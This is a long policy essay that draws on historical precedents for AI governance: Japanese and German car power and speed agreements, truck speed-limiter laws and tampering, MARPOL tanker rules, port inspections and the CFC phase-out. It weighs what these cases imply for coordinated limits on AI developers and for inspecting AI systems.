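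Regulators could write a waiver on the same pattern that lets developers agree on minimum precautions and a maximum safe pace, requires them to publish the terms, and forbids them to discuss how far each plans to exceed the minimum. An official could sit in on the meetings, whereas no regulator was present when the German engineers met.

The line is harder to draw for AI than for exhaust. A limit on capability research has to exempt safety research, or it will limit safety too, but the same experiment can serve both. Better monitoring, for example, may need a more capable monitoring model. Anthropic's 14-day bar already has this problem, and for now Anthropic decides each case alone. Under a joint agreement, rivals would have to decide together whether one company's safety project was really an attempt to get ahead, and each would have a commercial reason to say it was.

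## Limits on vehicle speed and power, by agreement and by law

Competitors have agreed to limit horsepower, which is much easier to define than capability research. From 1989 to 2004, Japanese car makers promised not to advertise more than 280 metric horsepower (about 276 in the American measure) for cars sold in Japan. German makers agreed to limit their cars to 250 km/h. European and Canadian laws require hauliers to limit the speed of their trucks. These are the closest precedents for a common limit on the power of AI systems, because each was meant to make competing products less powerful.

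### Japan's limit on horsepower

Japanese carmakers first limited speed. In the mid-1970s, the police and the government were worried about *bosozoku*, street gangs that sped through traffic on motorcycles and in cars. According to The Japan Times' *Why Japan finally got its foot off the brake* (2008), the carmakers' trade association, JAMA, suggested that its members mark speedometers only up to 180 km/h and fit a device that limited cars to that speed.

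The limit on power followed in 1989. More than 10,000 people a year had been dying on Japan's roads, and Car Throttle's *The Japanese Gentleman’s Agreement Explained* also mentions fears of a "horsepower war". Nobody in Japan could legally drive faster than 100 km/h, so buyers could hardly use the extra power, and the makers would lose little if they all gave it up. But a maker that stopped at 280 PS alone might have looked second-rate beside a rival advertising 350.

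The agreement covered advertised power, so a maker could comply by printing a false number. Car and Driver wrote in 2004 that the makers had endorsed the limit "at least on paper" (quoted in The Autopian's *It Might Be Time For A Gentleman’s Agreement*). Nissan sold its Skyline GT-R as a 280-horsepower car, but The News Wheel's *Moments in Car History* puts the real figure at about 320, citing the motoring journalist Doug DeMuro. That is one journalist's finding and not an official test, but if it is right, Nissan exceeded the limit by around 15 per cent while advertising a car that complied. Makers could still compete on power if enthusiasts learned the real numbers some other way.

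Foreign makers had never joined the agreement, and they kept building stronger cars. In July 2004 JAMA's Itaru Koeda told the press that the association had found no relationship between speed and road deaths, and he called for an end to the power limit. JAMA had an interest in this finding, because its members stood to sell stronger cars. The agreement ended on 7 October, when Honda launched its new Legend with a 300-horsepower engine (Honda, 2004).

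The 180 km/h limit outlasted it and still holds, according to Autocar India's *The curious case of the 250kph speed limiter*. A carmaker can't hide a breach with a false brochure, because anyone with a test track can measure how fast a car goes. The limit is also so far above the legal speed that few buyers miss the extra speed.

### Germany's limit on top speed

German carmakers limited top speed to avoid a stricter law. According to European Rubber Journal's *Carmakers are dropping 250kph speed limiters*, BMW began in 1987 by limiting its twelve-cylinder 750i to 250 km/h to defuse politicians' efforts to impose a speed limit on the autobahn. Jalopnik's *Why Did So Many German Performance Cars Cap Their Top Speed* gives the same motive but dates the limit to the 1970s and attributes it to pressure from the Green Party. The 1987 date is more plausible because the party was not founded until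 1980.

The makers gave up very little, because drivers in Europe could legally go 250 km/h or faster only on unrestricted stretches of the autobahn. But a general limit of 130 km/h would have removed one of the main reasons to buy a fast German car. AI companies could likewise use mild voluntary limits to make a law seem unnecessary.

Mercedes and Audi followed BMW in limiting their cars to 250 km/h, but Porsche never did, so it could sell to drivers who wanted to go faster. Mercedes later offered faster models as well. Few people buy such cars, but the profit on each is high, and Audi and BMW eventually wanted to match Porsche and Mercedes with models that could reach 300 or even 320 km/h. Just Auto's *Germany car makers dropping 250km/h speed limit* describes the makers as "quietly abandoning" the agreement. They could do so without permission because the agreement was not enforceable.

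A carmaker can sometimes limit speed without waiting for its rivals. Since May 2020 Volvo has limited all its models to 180 km/h for safety reasons. Most of its customers live where driving that fast is illegal anyway, so the limit probably takes little away from them and loses Volvo few sales to rivals. An AI developer that gave up capabilities its customers use every day would take much more away from them and lose substantial business to competitors.

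### Why hauliers did not all slow down by themselves

Heavy-truck operators use their trucks' top speed every day, so the main expense of a speed limiter is lost time. The limiter is a setting in the engine's computer that restricts the fuel supply once the truck reaches a chosen speed. Plonka, Byrne and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Ontario’s Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks*, note that it has been a standard feature of electronically controlled truck engines since the early 1990s. An operator therefore only has to switch it on, which costs almost nothing.

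Suppose the law lets a driver spend ten hours a day at the wheel, on a highway where trucks may do 120 km/h. A truck without a speed limiter can cover 1,200 km in that time, while one limited to 105 km/h can cover only 1,050 km. If the customer is 1,100 km away, the first truck arrives that evening and the second has to stop overnight. Owner-operators, drivers who own their trucks, told Transport Canada, the federal transport ministry, that such a stop could cost them a day's pay. Employed drivers may also lose pay, because American hauliers have traditionally paid by the mile. In a survey by the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small American operators, 81 per cent of drivers said they would prefer a company that did not limit its trucks' speed, all else being equal.

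Yet many large companies limited their trucks' speed long before any law made them. Transport Canada cites American surveys in which 60 per cent of heavy truck fleets did so, and because these were mostly the larger fleets, it estimates that they owned 77 per cent of the trucks. It found similar habits in Canada. Trucks burn more fuel at high speed, and Transport Canada calculated that the extra running costs above 105 km/h outweighed the time saved. Managers of large fleets also doubted that they lost many drivers over the limits, since they thought drivers looked at the whole pay package.

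So limiters put companies at a modest competitive disadvantage, which a large company with predictable routes could accept and still save money. Small operators mostly left their limiters off or set them high, usually because they thought drivers should be free to change speed to suit the traffic.

### How the law reached every truck

In 1992 a European Union directive made speed limiters compulsory on trucks over 12 tonnes, set at 90 km/h, and on buses over 10 tonnes, set at 100 km/h. In 2002 the EU extended the requirement to smaller vehicles, including trucks over 3.5 tonnes. Every member state had to pass a matching national law, so a haulier could not escape the limit by registering its trucks in another member state.

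Canada's rule began with two provinces. Quebec passed a law first but would not enforce it until another province passed one, according to Transport Topics' *Ontario Orders Speed Limiters on All Trucks Set at 65 mph*. Ontario did so in 2008, after two years of "intense lobbying" by its trucking association, Heavy Duty Trucking's *Speed Limiters To Become Mandatory In Ontario* (2008) reported. On 1 January 2009, both provinces began requiring most trucks of about 11.8 tonnes or more built after 1994 to have speed limiters set to no more than 105 km/h. They gave operators six months to adjust before charging anyone. Fines have since ranged from C$250 to C$20,000 in Ontario and, according to Québec Ministère des Transports' *Speed Limiter Control Measure*, from C$350 to C$1,050 in Quebec.

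The rule applies to any truck on the provinces' roads, wherever it comes from. An American driver bound for Toronto has to limit the truck or hand over the load at the border. This closes most of the coverage gap, because a trucker can't deliver goods to Toronto without driving there. Operators could still stay away, and 80 per cent of the American owner-operators Transport Canada interviewed beforehand said they would. They could also buy a tool for C$1,000 to C$2,000 and change the setting at the border in five or ten minutes, so that their trucks would not be limited at home.

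### Whether limiters prevented crashes

The largest American study, *Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations* (Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues, 2012), compared fleets that had chosen to limit their trucks' speed with fleets that had not. Its records from 20 fleets for 2007 to 2009 covered 15,866 crashes and about 138,000 truck-years (one truck-year is one truck in service for one year). Reviewers who didn't know which fleets used limiters identified 2,372 crashes that a limiter might have prevented or made less severe, such as a truck running into the vehicle ahead on a fast highway.

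After allowing for differences between fleets, Hanowski and colleagues estimated that fleets without limiters had 1.94 times as many of these relevant crashes per truck. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.07 to 3.49, so the true difference could be very small or very large. Averaged across fleets, the total crash rate was higher with limiters, at 11.2 per 100 truck-years compared with 9.1 without, but chance could easily explain that difference.

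Companies that limit their trucks may also care more about safety, and Hanowski and colleagues had no measure of this. They argue that a careful company would have fewer crashes of every kind, whereas the limited fleets had fewer only of the relevant kind. The argument has some force, but a company could be strict about speeding in particular and train its drivers accordingly. The study also lacked mileage data. If the unlimited trucks spent more of the year on fast highways, they would have had more of the relevant crashes even if limiters had no effect.

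Ontario's evaluation avoids self-selection because the law applied to careful and careless companies alike. Plonka and colleagues, who worked for the province's transport ministry, compared the three years before 2009 with the three years after. They looked at drivers whom police had found at fault in collisions on 100 km/h roads and measured the share who were at fault for speeding.

| Drivers at fault for speeding, out of all drivers at fault | 2006–2008 | 2010–2012 |
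|---|---|---|
| Large trucks | 46 of 4,320 (1.1%) | 11 of 3,817 (0.3%) |
| Other vehicles | 1,544 of 41,928 (3.7%) | 1,117 of 43,694 (2.6%) |

The share fell by 73 per cent for trucks and 30 per cent for other vehicles. The gap between the two is statistically significant but small in absolute terms. If the share for trucks had fallen only as fast as the share for other vehicles, about 28 truck drivers would have been at fault for speeding in the later period instead of 11, so the law may have prevented about 17 such cases in three years.

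Even that may overstate the limiters' effect. The share also fell by more than half for trucks on 80 km/h roads, from 29 of 2,118 to 9 of 1,599. Plonka and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers weren't making up lost time on slower roads. But a truck limited to 105 km/h can still exceed an 80 km/h limit by 25 km/h, so the limiter should have had much less effect there. Something else may have reduced the figures on both kinds of road. For example, police officers who knew that trucks had limiters may have been less inclined to blame speed. The recession of 2008 and 2009 also affected freight more than private driving.

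British figures also suggest that limiters prevent crashes, but they have the same weakness. Hanowski and colleagues report that the crash involvement rate of trucks with limiters fell 26 per cent between 1993, when Britain made limiters compulsory, and 2005, though the authorities thought other factors had contributed. Together, the studies make it likely that limiters prevent some high-speed crashes, but none shows that they reduce the total number of crashes.

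### Tampering

Ontario's inspectors check a truck's speed setting by plugging a reader into its engine computer. Drivers have found ways to falsify the reading. For example, the computer calculates the truck's speed partly from tyre size, so a driver who enters a false size can make it register 105 km/h when the truck is going faster.

For a year from August 2014, inspectors used laser speed guns to catch speeding trucks, then read the settings on their speed limiters. Of the 496 Ontario and Quebec drivers they stopped, 239 had a limiter setting of exactly 105 km/h. Another 138 trucks gave no reading, which may also have been a sign of tampering. Ontario law presumes that a truck doing 115 km/h or more has no working limiter, whatever setting an inspector's device displays. Of the 239 drivers, 132 were going between 110 and 114 km/h, and many had evidently learned that the presumption starts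 at 115.

These drivers had all been caught speeding, so we can't tell from these figures how common tampering was. In a separate check of 1,139 trucks in the winter of 2015–16, about a fifth were going faster than 105 km/h, compared with 92 per cent of 47 large buses, which are exempt from the law. Neither sample was random, but the difference is so large that the rule must have slowed most trucks despite the tampering.

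The rewards for cheating grow as other operators comply. If every other truck does 105 km/h, a driver who can do 112 gets the urgent loads. Transport Canada's *Learning from Others* describes tampering as a way for drivers to gain a competitive advantage and cites an estimate that 10 to 30 per cent of Australia's heavy vehicles had altered limiters. Australian ministers responded by making shippers and others who set impossible deadlines liable too. Under the model law, a company faces a fine of up to A$50,000 plus three times what it gained by breaking the rule. A company that gained A$100,000 would face a maximum fine of A$350,000, enough to deter it if the authorities catch two such breaches in seven. A fine tied to the gain works better here than a fixed one, since a driver could earn more from one fast delivery than the C$390 that is Ontario's most common penalty.

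### The American attempt and who would have gained

In the United States, large trucking companies asked for the rule themselves. In 2006 the American Trucking Associations, an industry federation, petitioned for a limit of 68 mph (109 km/h) on new trucks. Schneider National and nine other carriers filed a similar petition. In 2016 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed to require speed limiters on new vehicles over 26,000 pounds (11.8 tonnes). They asked for comments on limits of 60, 65 and 68 mph and estimated that a 65 mph limit would save between 63 and 214 lives a year.

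Small operators objected first that the rule would make roads more dangerous. Many states let trucks drive at 70 or 75 mph. OOIDA argued that if trucks had to go much slower than cars, more cars would run into the back of them, sideswipe them or collide with them on entrance and exit ramps. It added that limiters don't stop drivers from going too fast for rain or heavy traffic while staying within the legal limit, which is a far more common factor in truck crashes than breaking that limit. OOIDA also expected that drivers would be more tired because they would spend longer at the wheel, and would earn less because they would cover fewer miles.

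The point about rain and traffic is sound. The evidence on speed differences is mixed and mostly less alarming than OOIDA's prediction. In Ontario, the share of truck drivers in collisions who had been hit from behind rose only slightly, from 10.0 per cent before the rule to 10.5 per cent after it. In traffic simulations for Transport Canada, a 105 km/h limit made uncongested roads safer but could make busy ones more dangerous, because cars had less room to get around the slower trucks. OOIDA also backed an Ontario driver, Gene Michaud, who argued in court that the law endangered him. He won in 2012, but a higher court reversed the decision the next year, and in 2016 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case.

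Small operators could also suspect that large fleets wanted the law in order to raise their rivals' costs. Suppose a large fleet already limits its trucks to 65 mph and an owner-operator drives at 75 where that is legal. In ten hours, the fleet's truck covers 650 miles and the owner-operator covers 750, so he can win a 700-mile load that has to arrive the same day. If the law limits everyone to 65, he loses that advantage, while the fleet changes nothing and becomes more likely to get the load.

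Transport Canada's findings fit this suspicion. It noted that the proposed limits, 105 km/h in Canada and 68 mph in the United States, largely reflected what larger fleets already did. Fleet managers told it that a limit below 105 km/h would be more of a problem, although in the simulations the largest safety gains on uncongested roads came at 90 km/h. The companies thus supported the rule at a level that cost them little. FMCSA and NHTSA estimated that the U.S. rule could reduce the profits of some small owner-operators.

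But Transport Canada also expected few trips to be affected and most operators to save more on fuel than they lost in time. A common rule can remove a careful fleet's competitive penalty only by slowing its faster rivals, so it necessarily takes something from them. Both the fleet that calls such a rule a level playing field and the owner-operator who calls it an attack have a fair point. As with the AI companies' antitrust waiver, it matters more whether the public gains enough to justify the burden, which the American agencies never managed to work out.

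In 2022 FMCSA announced a revised plan that would also have covered existing trucks whose engine computers could limit speed. Of the 15,638 comments it received, more than 15,000 included objections and about 300 offered some support. Commenters are not a representative sample, but the opposition was clearly much better mobilised. FMCSA and NHTSA dropped both proposals on 24 July 2025. In their withdrawal notice, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025), they said they could not tell whether limiters would cause more crashes than they prevented, and that automatic braking might prevent many of the same crashes. They also objected that a federal limit would undercut states that had judged higher truck speeds safe, and cited President Trump's orders on deregulation.

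The agencies admitted in 2016 that they could not estimate how many crashes would be avoided, and nine years later nobody had done so. According to Transport Topics' *FMCSA Abandons Speed Limiter Proposals for Heavy Trucks*, they had never settled on a speed. They pointed out that operators may still limit their own trucks. But the carriers that petitioned in 2006 would still have to compete with rivals that don't.

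## Oil tanker rules and ships that register elsewhere

Ontario could make a visiting American truck obey its speed rule because the truck had to use Ontario's roads. A ship spends much of its time on the high seas, which belong to no country. There it is subject mainly to the laws of its flag state, the country where its owner chooses to register it. A Greek company can register a tanker in Liberia and never send it to either country.

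Most of the largest registries compete for foreign owners. World Ports' *UNCTAD* says these open registries accept foreign-owned ships with minimal nationality requirements, and critics call them flags of convenience. According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), the three largest registries at the start of the year were Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands. Together with Singapore and Hong Kong, they held 58 per cent of the world's carrying capacity. Owners who register abroad often want lower taxes and fees and more flexible rules, as BusinessDay reports of Nigerian shipowners.

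This gives registries a reason to be lenient. Suppose a registry earns $30,000 a year from a tanker and orders its owner to spend $1 million on pollution equipment. The owner can move the ship to a registry that doesn't require it. The strict registry then loses the fee to the lenient one, and any oil the tanker dumps probably washes up in a third country. Dempsey (1984), in *Compliance and Enforcement in International Law*, argued that flags of convenience significantly undermined the first treaty on oil pollution.

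### Why tankers dumped oil

An empty tanker needs water as ballast to keep it stable on the voyage back. Until the 1950s, crews pumped seawater into some of the cargo tanks and washed out the others with it. The water mixed with oil left on the tank walls, and captains discharged the mixture before they reached port because that was the cheapest way to get rid of the residue. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the leftover oil at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons for an average tanker. Tankers dumped at least a million tons a year this way, about twice as much as accidents spilled.

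The first treaty, signed in London in 1954, banned oily discharges within 50 nautical miles of the coast but mostly allowed them farther out. If another country reported a violation, the flag state, where the ship was registered, investigated and decided whether to prosecute. Szepes writes in *MARPOL 73/78* that flag states were generally reluctant to do so. In the 1960s, oil companies led by Shell introduced a method that reduced pollution but did not end it. Crews let the oil and water separate during the voyage, discharged the water from underneath and loaded the next cargo on top of the remaining oil. The companies did this partly to pre-empt regulation, much as BMW limited its cars to avoid a speed limit on the autobahn.

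A stricter treaty, MARPOL, followed in 1973. It would take effect only after at least 15 countries with half of the world's merchant tonnage had ratified it. Such a threshold protects the first countries to ratify, because it spares their shipowners the costs while most of the world's fleet stays outside the treaty. The threshold also delayed MARPOL, which governments had to revise in 1978 before enough of them would ratify it. It came into force in 1983.

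### Discharge limits and equipment rules

Under MARPOL, a tanker near the coast or in a specially protected area could discharge only water that left no visible trace of oil. Elsewhere, it could release up to 60 litres of oil per mile, and no more than 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity on any one ballast voyage. The voyage limit restricted a tanker that carries 100,000 tons to less than 7 tons of oil, compared with the 400 tons the ship might otherwise have dumped. The limit per mile alone would have let the same ship release 300,000 litres, or roughly 250 tons, over 5,000 miles.

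MARPOL also required equipment that would leave much less oil to discharge. Segregated ballast tanks hold only ballast water, which keeps it out of the cargo tanks. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of seawater. Large tankers built before 1980 needed one or the other, those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated tanks, and later ones needed both. According to the US National Academies Press, these rules apply to tankers of 20,000 tonnes deadweight and above, depending on their type, age and size.

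In *Regime design matters* (1994), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell treats the two sets of rules as a natural comparison. They applied to the same countries over the same period, and both gave shipowners strong economic reasons to cheat. Yet owners complied far more often with the equipment rules. The compliance figures below come from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996), which takes them from Mitchell's work.

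| | Discharge limits | Equipment rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who can detect a breach | Air and sea patrols; inspectors in oil-exporting ports | Inspectors in any port, and during construction |
| Who can punish it | The detecting state or the flag state, depending on the limit | The detecting state, which can also detain the ship |
| Effect on costs | Careful procedures could save $17,000 a voyage in oil | Segregated tanks cost $5 million per tanker, plus $1,500 a voyage |
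| Compliance | From 1954 to 1978, discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit | "Almost perfect" |

The result is surprising because the rule that could save oil did worse than the one that cost millions. The probable reason is that independent shipowners carried other companies' oil, so those companies would have received most of the savings. Mitchell notes that oil companies especially supported the 1/15,000 limit because it forced independent tanker owners to save oil they would otherwise have dumped. The companies also preferred discharge limits to compulsory equipment because the limits cost less.

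In his 1994 article, Mitchell attributes the success of the equipment rules to four features. First, violations were easy to see. A captain could dump oil at night, far from any patrol, but couldn't hide missing separate ballast tanks from an inspector on board. Second, the sanctions were severe, and countries were willing to use them. Third, governments could rely on existing institutions, which reduced their own costs. An owner who wanted a tanker without the tanks needed a shipyard to build it, an insurer to cover it and a classification society, a private body that inspects and certifies ships, to approve it. If these firms refused, the ship would never sail. Fourth, the equipment prevented violations instead of merely deterring them, because a ship with separate ballast tanks has little oily ballast to dump.

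Inspectors at loading ports had one way to detect violations of the 1/15,000 limit. If a tanker arrived with clean tanks, they could presume it had dumped its residue on the way. But this relied on inspectors in oil-exporting countries, which needed the tankers to come and suffered little from the pollution tankers caused elsewhere.

Some scholars took the tanker case as evidence that treaties work mainly through help, persuasion and openness, with little need for punishment. Downs and colleagues argue instead that governments comply with most treaties because the treaties require little more than they would have done anyway, much as a school orchestra makes few mistakes when it chooses easy music. In their model of a tariff treaty, two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5 per cent tariff cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

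The equipment rules were demanding. Governments of shipping countries objected to the cost, and agreed largely to avert an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. The rules therefore support Downs and colleagues' view that a demanding treaty needs real penalties. Transparency also mattered, because inspectors could penalise only the violations they could see.

Pollution also fell. Szepes cites estimates that ships released 2 million tons of oil a year in the late 1980s and 450,000 tons by 2007, and credits MARPOL with the drop. The estimates are rough and come from different sources, and they don't show how much of the drop came from the equipment rules rather than the discharge limits or other changes in shipping. Still, they make it unlikely that owners fitted the equipment and kept dumping as much oil as before.

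### How ports inspect foreign ships

Under MARPOL, any country a ship visits can inspect it, a power called port state control. An inspector goes aboard and asks for the ship's International Oil Pollution Prevention certificate, issued by the flag state or by a classification society on its behalf. If the certificate is valid and nothing looks wrong, the inspection can end there. If the inspector has clear grounds for suspicion, a detailed inspection follows. According to the guidelines in RISK4SEA's *App. 3*, a detailed inspection of a tanker should cover the cargo tanks, the pump room and how the crew disposes of oily residue. Some faults only call for a report to the flag state, but the port can detain a ship that presents an unreasonable threat to the sea.

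Detention costs the owner far more than a typical fine. Downs and colleagues quote Mitchell's estimate of $20,000 a day in lost business. An owner who had saved $5 million by leaving out the ballast tanks would lose all of it after 250 days of detention. A tanker without the tanks could easily be detained that long, since adding them is major shipyard work and every other port could detain it too. Detection is almost certain, so by the reasoning in the two-developer example, the penalty need only slightly exceed the gain from cheating.

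A ship can't escape MARPOL's rules by registering in a country that never joined the treaty. Under RISK4SEA's guidelines, inspectors should hold such ships to the treaty's construction and equipment standards even though the ships carry no certificate. This narrows the gap in the treaty's coverage, much as trade bans do in the later treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals.

Ports with strict inspections may lose business to laxer ports nearby. In 1982, maritime authorities from 14 European countries signed the Paris memorandum on port state control to prevent this. Each agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports, and they shared the results. A ship that had just passed in Rotterdam could usually avoid another full inspection in Hamburg. A ship with a bad record was likely to get more attention in all the members' ports. The group, which now includes Canada, inspects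 risky ships more often and can ban a ship after repeated detentions. Other regions have copied the arrangement.

Port inspections have also changed what shipowners want from a registry. The Paris group sorts flags into white, grey and black lists according to how their ships perform, and inspectors check ships with poorly rated flags more often. A registry that tolerates bad ships therefore causes delays for its good customers. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) reports that growth is now concentrated in the most trusted flags, which offer compliance and white-list performance.

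The improvement is real but easy to overstate. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registries each had at most one potential weakness on the International Chamber of Shipping's 19 criteria. But the Chamber represents shipowners, who choose these registries. Lloyd's List reports that Panama, one of the five, remained on the Paris group's grey list in 2025. The corresponding Tokyo-based group for Asia kept Panama on its white list.

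Private certification can fail in the same way as registration. Maritime Reporter (1992) warned that classification societies competed so fiercely that most substandard ships could probably get a certificate from one of them. It added that human error might cause up to 90 per cent of marine disasters, and equipment rules do not improve a badly trained crew.

### America's double-hull rule

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled about 35,000 tons of crude oil. The next year Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which required tankers to have a double hull, made of two layers of steel with a gap between them. If a rock pierces only the outer layer, the oil stays in. The rule covered all vessels carrying oil in bulk in American waters, wherever they were registered, and MarineLink reports that it was to be phased in by 2015.

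The United States failed to get double hulls into MARPOL in 1978, when it needed other governments to agree. In 1990 it made them a condition of access to its own market instead. American law didn't bind a Liberian-registered tanker in the middle of the Atlantic, but the tanker had to comply with it to deliver oil to Texas. Few owners of large tankers could afford to give up such a big importer, and a tanker built with a double hull for American ports also has one when it sails elsewhere.

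The United States proposed an international double-hull rule in November 1990, and one was added to MARPOL two years later. Owners who were already paying for double hulls had a reason to want the same rule for their rivals. So did other coastal countries, which could expect more old tankers in their ports once American ports turned them away.

It is harder to tell whether the rule reduced pollution. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) concluded that the law's effects were difficult to separate from other factors. It could not even establish whether older tankers polluted more, because the Coast Guard's spill database identified the vessel in only about 10 per cent of major casualties. Many tankers also still had single hulls, because the rule was being phased in. The 1990 law is therefore much better evidence that one large market can bind foreign ships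 than that double hulls made spills smaller.

### Tankers that avoid inspection

Port inspections and market access affect only ships that need those ports. Sanctions on countries such as Russia and Iran have created a separate trade, which carries their oil to buyers who do not enforce the sanctions. The tankers in this shadow fleet are often old. OSRL, a company that responds to oil spills, says some have hull types that mainstream shipping had phased out, and the fleet's tankers commonly operate without the usual insurers and classification societies. World Ports reports that flag-hopping, in which ships repeatedly switch registries, surged as sanctions grew and regulation tightened.

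Some of these ships have no real registry. According to Lloyd's List's *The Daily View*, fake registries and invented insurance are so common that governments struggle to tell a very lax registry from a fake one. Baltic countries routinely ask passing tankers for proof of insurance, and some of the certificates they receive are obvious forgeries. These countries also have much less power over a ship passing through international waters than over one that enters port.

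Excluding an unsafe ship can therefore protect a port without making the sea safer. The Maritime Executive's *Safety Oversight Must Not Be Pushed Out of Sight*, an opinion piece drawing on the experience of the Indian classification society IRClass, points out that a ship that loses its established certification may continue trading under a less transparent flag. Classification societies have a financial interest in this argument, since they lose fees when they drop such ships, but the growth of the shadow fleet supports it.

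The Atlantic Council's *The deterioration of the global maritime order* (2025) warns that several large countries now undermine the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body that oversees MARPOL. It proposes that willing countries form an "elite league" with stricter rules on pollution or insurance. Like the American double-hull law, these rules could bind ships that need the members' ports, but they would leave the shadow fleet largely untouched and could even drive more ships into it.

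### Why software is harder to inspect

The tanker rules suggest that governments can more easily impose a common limit if it is built into the product, where an inspector can see it, than if it depends on how people behave when nobody is watching. AI developers could build limits into their systems too, but software is much easier to change than a ship. If a regulator checked that an AI agent could spend no more than $1,000 a day, the developer could pass the inspection and raise the limit the next day. A shipowner would need a shipyard to alter a tanker's ballast tanks. Resetting a truck's speed limiter is easier than that, but it still takes the driver a few minutes and a special tool.

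An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the approved model and later check that the company is still running the same file. This would reveal a changed model, but it could miss changes to an agent's budget, tools and permissions, which are often set in separate software. The company could also run a second, unrestricted copy in another country. Large data centres are easier to find and slower to rebuild than software, so limits on computing power are more like the equipment rules for tankers.

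Once a tanker had the ballast tanks, its crew had little oily ballast to dump and so little reason to break the discharge rule. Even a limit on computing power would lack this advantage, because a developer would still want more computing power and would gain by getting it secretly.

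## The ban on ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled refrigerators, filled insulating foam and propelled hairspray. Substitutes eventually left companies little reason to use them, just as separate ballast tanks left tanker crews little reason to dump oil. Governments agreed to halve CFC production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later to end it. According to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), the treaty has halted 99 per cent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals. But the first serious limit was a national one that bound only American companies.

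### The American aerosol ban

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs rise slowly into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. At the time, Americans used nearly half of the world's CFCs, mostly in spray cans. They soon cut their demand for sprays by more than half, according to Sunstein (2007) in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs as propellants except for essential uses. This cost consumers little, because other propellants worked.

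Most European governments refused to follow. Britain earned foreign exchange from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that DuPont and other American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the global market because of the ban, while ICI and France's Atochem went on selling CFCs for sprays.

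Most of this loss was probably an absolute cost. CFCs were expensive to transport relative to their price, so factories mainly served nearby customers. American producers lost those customers to other propellants. A worldwide ban would not have brought them back, but it would have put ICI and Atochem in the same position. Instead, the Americans were left with idle capacity and could not raise CFC prices faster than inflation for more than a decade.

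In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to ban CFCs in sprays too, which would have added no costs for American companies. Meanwhile, those companies faced a second national rule. In 1980 the EPA had formally found that CFCs from refrigeration and other uses were also a danger, which obliged it to act, but the Reagan administration did not. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued and won a settlement that required a decision by 1986. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* says the administration knew that, without a treaty, only American companies would be barred from using CFCs.

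### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. For years it argued that regulators should wait for better science, but in September 1986 it called for a worldwide limit on emissions. DuPont wrote that current emissions posed no immediate hazard but that nobody could name a safe rate of growth. It added that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective", partly because of trade. It also said that substitutes could reach the market in about five years if companies had a reason to develop them.

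DuPont still opposed deep cuts in March 1988, when a scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent. Within days DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the company said the findings had convinced it that the treaty's 50 per cent cut was too weak.

Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, largely accepts the scientific explanation. His Grist article *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011) says that DuPont's 1986 announcement was a response to evidence of the risk and had nothing to do with the availability of substitutes. DuPont had stopped its research on substitutes around 1980. American producers "screamed bloody murder" about a 50 per cent cut during the treaty negotiations, and the important technical advances came only from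 early 1988. Parson rejects the claim that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough and used the treaty against its European rivals. He traces it to a 1993 paper that, he says, uncritically repeated what ICI executives had said.

Maxwell and Briscoe defend a commercial explanation that does not require a secret breakthrough. The two most common CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. Producers expected to sell the substitutes for 5 to 10 times as much, and making them took complex chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep small competitors out. But no customer would pay that price while CFCs were still available, so the new market depended on governments restricting CFCs. DuPont was also well placed to develop substitutes first. Falkner (2005) reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that it had spent about $70 million on them in the late 1970s and more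 than $45 million in 1989 alone, the largest such effort of the time. DuPont's CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, as Smith (1998) notes in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, which rules out a third explanation, that the company wanted to replace CFCs because its patents were running out.

Neither explanation is sufficient. If DuPont had expected a large profit from a ban, it would hardly have fought the 50 per cent cut until after the treaty was signed. But science alone doesn't explain why it insisted on an international limit, or why, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, its support depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage. The most plausible account is that new evidence and the lawsuit made American restrictions likely, and DuPont then preferred a rule that also bound ICI. The profits it expected made that choice easier, though some never came,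 because electronics makers switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards, and Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs.

### What one country could achieve alone

The American government had its own reasons to act. Sunstein reproduces the EPA's estimates of what would happen with no controls, with American cuts alone, and with the protocol.

| EPA projections | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
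|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefit to the United States (1985 dollars) | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States (1985 dollars) | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |

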